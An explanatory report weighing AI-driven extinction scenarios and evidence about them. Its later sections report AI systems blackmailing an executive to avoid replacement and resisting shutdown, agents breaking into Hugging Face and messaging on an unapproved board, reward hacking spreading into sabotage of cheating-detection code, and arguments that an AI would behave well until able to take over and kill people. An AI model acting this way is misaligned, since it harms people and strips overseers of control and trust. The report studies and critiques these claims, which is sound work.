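*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers five short stories, each ending in omnicide, for skeptics who ask how AI could wipe out humanity. Its decision tree sorts the stories by whether the omnicide was intentional and, if so, who intended it: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system itself. AI systems with aims of their own raise separate problems, but people drive the other four stories.

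Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from the law of murder and call an omnicide intentional if the killer meant to kill anyone, even just a few people. So if a country attacks one enemy and the war ends up killing nearly everyone, they count the omnicide as intentional, although most people would call it an accident. Only one of the four stories involves anyone who wants humanity to end.

Only the story about individuals allows for the death of everyone. The others end with the deaths of "most" or "almost all" humans, so extinction would require a further step that kills the survivors.

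### Who would want everyone dead?

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers had studied dangerous tools in detail but mostly ignored the people who might use them. Torres argued that a planet with one doomsday weapon and warlike inhabitants is more likely to destroy itself than a planet with many such weapons and peaceful inhabitants.

Torres then imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button. To press it on purpose, a person would have to want everybody else dead and not mind dying too. That rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to run the world or change it. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he expects to outlive him. The remaining candidates are a superintelligent AI, some religious extremists, some radical environmentalists, and people with a private grudge against the world.

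Torres knew of no notable group that wanted to destroy both the world and itself. Religious groups have had one of these motives without the other. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, meant its own followers to survive. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves but didn't attack anyone else.

Individuals have come closer. The two teenagers who murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999 also killed themselves, and Torres thinks they would have pressed the doomsday button. Torres also thinks James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children, would probably have sterilised everyone if he could. These are guesses about people who have since died, and pressing a button is much easier than carrying out a secret project for years. But Torres is right that typical killers are a poor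 guide, since one exceptional person could be enough to cause extinction.

### Plots with fewer people

If one person in ten million wanted everyone dead and would act on it, there would be about 820 such people worldwide. Few of them would have the skills to do much, and those who wanted to work together would have to find each other without attracting attention. If each member of a plot had a 10 percent chance of backing out or giving it away, a group of 20 would have about a 12 percent chance of avoiding both, while a group of three would have a 73 percent chance. An AI system that did the work of 17 experts would therefore make the plot much more dangerous, even if the weapon were no deadlier. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists among the main risks that automated research might let a terrorist group, or even one person, develop a devastating weapon quickly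 and in secret.

AI has already replaced some human labour in hostile operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only a few times. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing login details that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

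If the estimate is roughly right, a small team can now do the work of a much larger one, at least in computer espionage. But the hackers were apparently government-backed professionals, and everything they wanted was on a computer. Making a weapon that could kill everyone would require physical work, and in the largest trial so far, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the biology laboratory.

A company whose AI is used in a plot may also expose the plotters, as a human recruit might by going to the police. Anthropic noticed the hackers, banned their accounts and told the victims. Plotters who ran a model on their own computers wouldn't face that risk.

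In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, people use cheap simulations of the real world to act out atrocities and compete to shock each other. They begin to joke about destroying humanity, and a few adopt it as a serious cause. Several groups and their AI systems rehearse an attack in simulation until they have removed every flaw, then carry it out.

The rehearsal is the most important step in this story because it is supposed to make an implausibly complicated plot reliable. The simulation would have to predict how governments, armies and billions of frightened people would react to something that had never happened, and there is no evidence that anyone can build such a simulation. The authorities could also use the same simulations to practise stopping an attack. The earlier step, from pretend violence to real violence, isn't well supported either. The American Psychological Association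 found insufficient evidence in 2020 that violent video games cause violent behaviour.

### A company at war with its government

In the story about institutions, robotics companies no longer need the rest of the economy, because their robots mine the materials and build more robots. Governments feel threatened but can't agree on laws, and the companies' employees become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. One company destroys some foreign spy drones and launches an unauthorised counterattack. Its own government sends in the police, then the army, and similar conflicts break out elsewhere. Another company has secretly developed a deadly pathogen and a vaccine for its staff. It releases the pathogen and offers the vaccine in return for the company's safety. The negotiations fail, and most of humanity dies.

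Companies have fought wars before. The East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men in the early nineteenth century, roughly twice the size of the British army. But the story depends most on the company's decision to release the pathogen, which has no such precedent. The threat would be useful only until the company carried it out. Afterwards the employees would have lost most of their friends and relatives, and the surviving soldiers would have every reason to attack. Release is still possible, because desperate people sometimes make terrible decisions. But if the vaccine worked, the employees would survive and the species would not go extinct.

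### Careless organisations and races between them

Torres thinks far more people could cause such a disaster by mistake than would do so on purpose. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues described how this could happen with AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). One cause is a badly run organisation. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that the cold might damage its seals, and seven people died. AI developers have also had small failures. In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the score they were using to train a language model. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could.

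Hendrycks and his colleagues also blame competition. A company that spends six months testing a product may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so every company may cut corners even if all of them would rather be careful. Having more companies also means more chances for an accident. If ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident is nearly 10 percent.

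A company's carelessness could cause extinction only if its AI already controlled something capable of killing everyone. The reversed sign in 2019 did no harm because the model could only write text. Carelessness and haste explain how safeguards fail, sometimes several at once, better than they explain extinction itself.

Martin makes a similar distinction. He considers slow social breakdown from AI very plausible but not especially likely to end in an existential catastrophe, because it has no obvious path to one unless dangerous weapons also spread. He considers war less plausible but more dangerous. He says these ratings come from intuition, not rigorous evidence.

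### Automated escalation

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story about states in which robots and cheap solar power make countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from a war. Armies replace their soldiers with millions of drones and let AI systems command them. Politicians who want to look tough program the drones with "red lines" and automatic responses. When one country crosses a line, the response crosses another, and the fighting spreads faster than anyone can stop it, with the machines still fighting as people die.

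The crucial step is that people lose the chance to stop automated systems from escalating a conflict. Financial markets provide some evidence that such systems can drive each other to extremes. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, and most of the fall and recovery took place within about half an hour. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but two armies at war have no similar authority that can make both of them pause.

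In a 2024 simulation, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and people playing war games sometimes escalate too, so the experiment is better evidence that models are unpredictable than that they consistently tend toward war.

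Automation would be most dangerous if it removed someone like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his computer's warning in 1983. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding and doesn't cover the systems that would advise the people making that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent reviews, detailed records and tests with human operators for AI used in military decisions and in systems close to nuclear weapons, because AI may leave people less time to respond.

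A government might also misjudge how much force it could safely use. As Torres points out, a state that wanted to defeat the world with nuclear missiles would have to know how many it could fire without causing a nuclear winter that killed everyone. But even the worst modelled nuclear winter leaves survivors. The drones in the story might kill more people than missiles would, but there is no obvious reason why drones built to fight other drones would look for farmers in countries that aren't at war. Automated escalation is therefore a good explanation of how a catastrophic war could start, but it doesn't explain well how that war could kill everyone.

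### Why states and markets serve people

People could also lose control of the world without a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to shoot.

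If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, that need would fade. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that didn't. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that investors would ask why they should put money into human workers who would be less competitive. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens.

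People could use one institution to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But everyone would then depend on the government at a time when it no longer depended on them. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The comparison with oil states also suggests a limit to the argument, because several Gulf monarchies get most of their money from oil and still give their citizens generous benefits. Rich countries also support millions of retired people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still run those governments, and that retired people can vote. No state has yet been able to do without people entirely, so there is no historical case that could settle the matter.

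Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that people would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down, or governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than humans losing it altogether. He also doubts that a few dozen political and business leaders with truthful AI advisers would let themselves lose control. He thinks that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, the disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

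This is a strong objection to the economic part of the argument but a weaker one to the political part, because ownership depends on a state that enforces it. An owner who can't understand what his companies do, and whose property depends on police he doesn't control, may stay rich only as long as the machines' instructions allow it. Davidson would answer that those instructions come from people. The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems would serve particular people or organisations, such as a ministry or company, that can keep pursuing their own interests whoever is nominally in charge.

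Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. He says accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, political movements and conflict. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts at correction and argue that these could backfire or that automated police could prevent protests. But such police don't exist yet, and people may resist long before they do. Resistance might not make the world safer, though. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from how societies react to the expectation of very powerful AI, and a panic or a war could start before AI had taken control of anything.

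### From lost influence to death

Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss how people could lose influence and say very little about how they would then die. They say people need substantial resources to flourish, so a permanent loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They suggest AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, or companies could stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also shows job losses leaving people unable to afford to survive. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long.

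In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional extinction, robots become popular companions and then gain legal rights. By 2030 they are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels are more profitable than crops, so they gradually cover the farmland. People protest, but nobody with power needs them, and most of those who are left starve.

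The story depends on machines taking the farmland. Crops cover about 1.6 billion hectares. If solar farms on that land produced an average of 10 watts per square metre, they would supply about 160 terawatts, roughly eight times the world's current power use. If world energy use grew by 10 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 22 years. So the story isn't physically absurd, but machines seeking cheap power would have good reason to cover the deserts first.

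Poverty alone wouldn't kill everyone. The world uses about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so even 44,000 people, the highest estimate of a minimum viable population, would need less than 100 square kilometres. They would probably need more without modern fertiliser, but some people already live largely outside markets. Humanity would die out only if the machine economy took or poisoned the land of every such group. This could happen without hostility, just as people have wiped out many other species by using the places where they lived. But those species had no property or governments to protect them, and in Davidson's version of the future some people would still have both. If a few people controlled all the machines, everyone else might be at their mercy, but humanity would survive as long as the owners and their children did.

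Kulveit and colleagues suggest that culture poses a different danger. In the past, an ideology that killed too many of its followers had nobody left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers. Davidson is convinced that AI might remove this limit on dangerous ideas, but he points out that people have a strong instinct to stay alive and would resist such ideas if they still had money and power.

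Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed, if people had too few children. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out this possibility because their subject is killing. Birth rates could fall this low as a result of disempowerment if, for example, many people preferred AI companions to human partners. If women had an average of one child each, the population would roughly halve every generation and fall from 8.2 billion to 5,000 in about 21 generations, or some 600 years. But a few religious communities have many children even in rich countries, and they would make up more and more of the population as everyone else's numbers fell. The decline would end in extinction only if these communities stopped having large families too.

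## How could an AI system's own design lead to extinction?

The last kind of killer in Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree is an AI system with aims of its own. If such a system killed everyone, that would be machine design failure, caused by misalignment between the system's goal and the intended one.

The fullest recent statement of this danger is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill everybody. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version. The argument has five premises:

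1. Companies build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training gives those systems goals that differ from the intended ones.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so a capable system will try to secure both.
4. A sufficiently capable system could overcome human resistance.
5. All humans would then die.

If each premise were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, extinction by this route would be about 33 percent likely. If the last premise were only 25 percent likely, the figure would drop to about 10 percent. Many versions of the argument leave out that last premise. The six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lead to permanent disempowerment, not extinction.

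### Systems that pursue goals

A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular result, even if it has no feelings. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches for another way to win whenever its opponent blocks a plan. Long tasks in the real world involve many unexpected problems, so a system that can finish them must also be able to find another way when a plan fails. Customers will pay for that ability, and AI companies are openly trying to provide it.

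This premise is the easiest to accept, but the goal may be small. Stockfish's goal doesn't extend beyond the end of the game. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) might spend ten hours repairing a program and have no preference about what happens the following week. The rest of the argument requires a goal that depends on the distant future or a large part of the world. Training a system to run a company for years would be more likely to produce such a goal than training it to fix software.

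### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers choose a way to score a modern AI system's output, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers in the system until the scores improve. The system's goals result from this process. Engineers don't write them in, and researchers can't yet reliably read them from the numbers.

Training can go wrong in two ways. In a failure of "outer alignment", the score rewards something other than what people want. If users rate the answers, for example, the system may learn to flatter them. In a failure of "inner alignment", the score rewards the right thing, but the system adopts some other goal that happened to produce high scores in training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

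The analogy with evolution is imperfect because developers can try to examine their systems and deliberately correct them, which evolution couldn't do. Language models also learn from human writing, which may give them goals much closer to human ones than a random process would.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct a bad goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any final goal, even calculating the digits of pi forever, is compatible with almost any degree of intelligence. This claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to become kind. But it only concerns which combinations are possible, not how often training produces a bad one.

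Two experiments from 2025 give some direct evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

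In the other experiment, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the code in about 12 percent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. Both experiments show that training can change a system's behaviour far beyond the task, in ways the trainers didn't choose, and that fairly simple changes can prevent much of the damage, at least in present models.

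### Why power would be useful

The claim that most goals make power useful goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his example, a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off.

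Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Systems with different goals can share instrumental ones, just as drivers going to different cities all stop for fuel. A machine that calculates pi will reach more digits if it keeps running, has more computers, and prevents anyone from giving it a new goal. Even a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it had no better use for them.

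Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in 2021. Suppose a robot can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, staying on will be best nine times out of ten. Their theorems count goals in a similar way. For any goal, swapping its values among the outcomes in every possible way produces a set of goals, most of which favour the choice that keeps more options open.

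But developers don't pick goals at random. They can reward a system for switching off when told to, which makes the tenth case much more likely than the count suggests. Staying switched on also falls far short of taking over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the theorems and the leading informal argument, and concludes that neither establishes a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

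In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that they will, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power. A copper mine, for example, is more useful than a newspaper for some goals and less useful for others. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the claim is stronger for systems that people can't safely test than for those they can.

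### What tests and accidents have shown

In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by having each one handle email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages don't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. In another version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it stated that it was being tested.

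The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a program would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, and the interference stopped. The model seems to have been trying to finish its work under conflicting instructions. That fits instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a fear of death, but it also shows that better instructions can easily change the result.

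Training can help too. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research reported that training o3 to reason about written rules against deception cut its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, so the researchers couldn't be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

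More recent models have gone further. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated attacks by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testers had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. The model attacked the software supply chains of targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

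By then a real attack had already taken place. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI reported that it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

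In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These cases are good evidence that training produces behaviour its designers don't intend. They also support part of the claim about instrumental goals, because the agents at Hugging Face gained new access in order to achieve something else. But their apparent aim was to understand a test. METR's main findings don't suggest that they were trying to keep running for years or to control people, and OpenAI was able to act against them once it knew. Breaking into a company's computers also falls far short of overcoming the world's governments, and the incident provides no evidence about whether an AI that overcame them would kill everyone.

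*Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting badly chosen scores, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That could be right, but we would also expect to find no clear example if the prediction that AI systems will seek power were wrong.

MIRI also argues that a system that can't yet take over has an incentive to behave well until it can, so good behaviour in a test where takeover is impossible reveals little. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticise this kind of reasoning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one of the critiques that 80,000 Hours lists. Their criticism is fair if bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it. The claim about unintended goals is easier to test, though, since the 2025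 experiments could have found no evidence of them. Nobody knows how to safely test the claim about what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking over.

Developers' own ratings are far from predictions of extinction. In October 2025 Anthropic described the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 contributing substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which it had never before given to any model. The level measures what the model can do and doesn't directly measure its goals, but a misaligned system with those abilities would be harder to contain.

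### Could people stop it?

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people and never sleep. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI admits that this wouldn't produce 200 years of technology, because experiments take time. For example, a cell culture grows at the same rate however clever the scientists are. But such scientists would plan each experiment very carefully, run simulations first, and favour tiny machines or microbes that multiply quickly. They could also prepare several attacks at once and hide them all until one was ready.

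This is a good argument that people would be badly outmatched in research, but it is weaker on the steps between an invention and control of the world. RAND's team thought that an AI would also need physical systems, human helpers and secrecy, and the self-copying machines that would make conquest fast don't exist yet. One of the main disagreements is whether enough intelligence could overcome these obstacles. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

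Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They argue that new methods spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies wait for evidence that a product is reliable. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Even if people can't limit an AI system's intelligence, they can limit its power by restricting its access, monitoring it, and securing important systems against any attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

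The last point works well against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that understands them and has other goals, because such a machine could do every small job perfectly. The Hugging Face attack can support either side. The agents obtained access that nobody had given them, and OpenAI needed a week to connect them to the attack, so limits on access are harder to enforce than the essay suggests. But the failure came early and did limited harm, and OpenAI later withheld a model that failed its tests, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor think a normal technology becomes safe. Their case depends on future failures also being small enough to recover from, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone.

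Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that today's language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger may be further away, but whatever replaces these models could still be dangerous. His more direct objection is that the urge to dominate comes from our history as a social species, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build machines with guardrails they have to obey. Omohundro and Bostrom would agree that a machine need not have such an urge, but they claim that control would be useful to it anyway. LeCun's answer therefore depends mainly on the guardrails, and nobody has shown that they would work in a system much more intelligent than its designers.

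### Would everyone then die?

MIRI gives three reasons, not all equally strong, why an AI that took over the world might kill people. People might threaten it, it could use the matter in their bodies or the resources they live on, or its industry might make the planet uninhabitable.

People would threaten a superintelligence mainly because they could build another one with different goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing this an urgent aim for a new superintelligence, because it doesn't control when a rival might be built. That could explain an early and very violent attack, but not why the AI would go on to kill everyone. Destroying the chip factories and data centres would remove the danger, and the people of a Pacific fishing village wouldn't build a rival anyway. An AI that still needed people to maintain its machines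 would also have a reason to keep some people alive.

The second reason is best known from a slogan, repeated by MIRI, that an AI could use people's atoms "for something else". The literal argument is weak because all living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, and the world economy extracts that much material every day or two. Land, water and sunlight, which people need to survive, would be worth far more to an AI than human bodies. Even so, an AI could take most of the world's farmland and still leave enough for a few thousand people.

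Death as a side effect of industry is the most convincing of the three because it could reach everyone. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A rough calculation shows how heat from industry could do this. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After 13 doublings, industry would give off more heat than the planet absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would have to warm by roughly 50 °C or more to shed it. No island or ordinary shelter would protect anyone for long. Growth on that scale would require an energy source beyond the sunlight that already reaches the Earth, such as fusion. At one doubling a year, it would take 13 years. MIRI thinks the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months, which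 by this route would require a doubling every week or two.

The usual reply is that the AI might care about people just a little. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare people would end up killing everyone. But he argues that even a very weak preference for sparing them could be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually gather in space.

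He puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die on average. Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industry. The rest comes from killing that helps the AI win or keep power, and from the smaller chance that it actively wants people dead.

These figures depend heavily on a guess about whether the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that it would, and a 20 percent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, which gives about a 70 percent chance that a slight reason exists and is enough. One reader replied that he couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 percent, which would lower Greenblatt's 70 percent to about 10. Experiments on present systems can't show which of them is closer. Greenblatt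 also defines extinction differently from this report. He doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without extinction in his sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI slightly fond of people might edit them into something it liked better, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that greatly outnumber us. This is a persuasive case that the future would not be good, but a less persuasive one that humans would go extinct, because in several of the examples people survive in a miserable or controlled condition. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also think that even a small enclosure of happy humans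 is unlikely.

Trade is another possible reason for an AI to spare people. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. People can't explain the job to ants, so they don't hire them, but an AI could easily talk to us.

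But gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage. If the land that feeds a worker would earn more covered in computers, the AI does better by taking the land. MIRI's example is the horse, which people stopped needing once they had cars. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. *But why would the AI kill us?* attributes the survival of the remaining horses to some people liking them. So trade alone might protect a few useful people for a while, but in the long run their survival would again depend on whether the AI cared about them.

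Caution might also keep an AI from wiping out humanity. Bostrom observed that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence, perhaps one watching how it behaved. Greenblatt adds that it might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Neither writer claims to know whether such possibilities would persuade an AI to spend a billionth of its resources on protecting humans.

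Greenblatt's average of half the population dead also leaves out a disagreement about what a takeover would look like. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks it would kill almost everyone or almost no one, much as airline accidents usually kill everyone or no one. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so an AI that didn't want to kill them would have to disarm them first, and one that didn't mind killing them would have a reason to kill everyone. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average. His argument is strongest if people can still resist. If the AI had quietly disarmed them years earlier, as the Existential Risk Observatory imagines, they would be no danger to it, and even very slight concern for them could be enough for it to keep them alive.

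## How likely is extinction, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Greenblatt's and Levin's percentages are personal guesses about something that has never happened. Natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and volcanoes, are easier to assess because humans have long lived with them.

### Two million years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. Suppose the risk of extinction, r, is the same every year. The probability of surviving for T years is then approximately:

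P(survival) = exp(−rT)

The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old. If r were 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million. Setting the chance at 10 percent and solving for r gives:

r = ln(10) / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 870,000 a year

That is about 1 in 8,700 a century. If the risk were any higher, such a long record would have had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. This doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is lower.

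Using the record of the whole genus is generous, because the genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out during those 2 million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the same calculation for our species alone gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year.

As with the cosmic-ray argument, only survivors can look back at such a record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a step to their model in which a species becomes able to study its own past. If this step took a million years on average but extinction came after only 1,000 years on average, very few species would reach it, and those that did would typically have taken about 1,000 years. They would therefore see a shorter record than ours. With this step in the model, allowing for survivorship raised the limit by less than a factor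 of two.

The argument would fail if a species always needed about 200,000 years to develop science, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that requirement implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could apparently have been much faster. The geological record also suggests a low natural risk. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years.

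The risk researcher Seth Baum objected in 2023 that the limit ignores how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already noted that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and that air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, modern conditions would have to make it at least 14 times as dangerous as the team's most cautious limit allows. Baum's objection is more convincing for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, since people who don't depend on cities and trade would be little more vulnerable than their ancestors.

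### Estimates for human-made causes

The same method provides almost no information about the risk from new technologies. Humanity has survived 81 years of nuclear weapons, which, by the formula, rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3 percent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the crisis would have carried at least as much extinction risk as about 290 years of natural hazards at the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. This calculation depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is an assumption.

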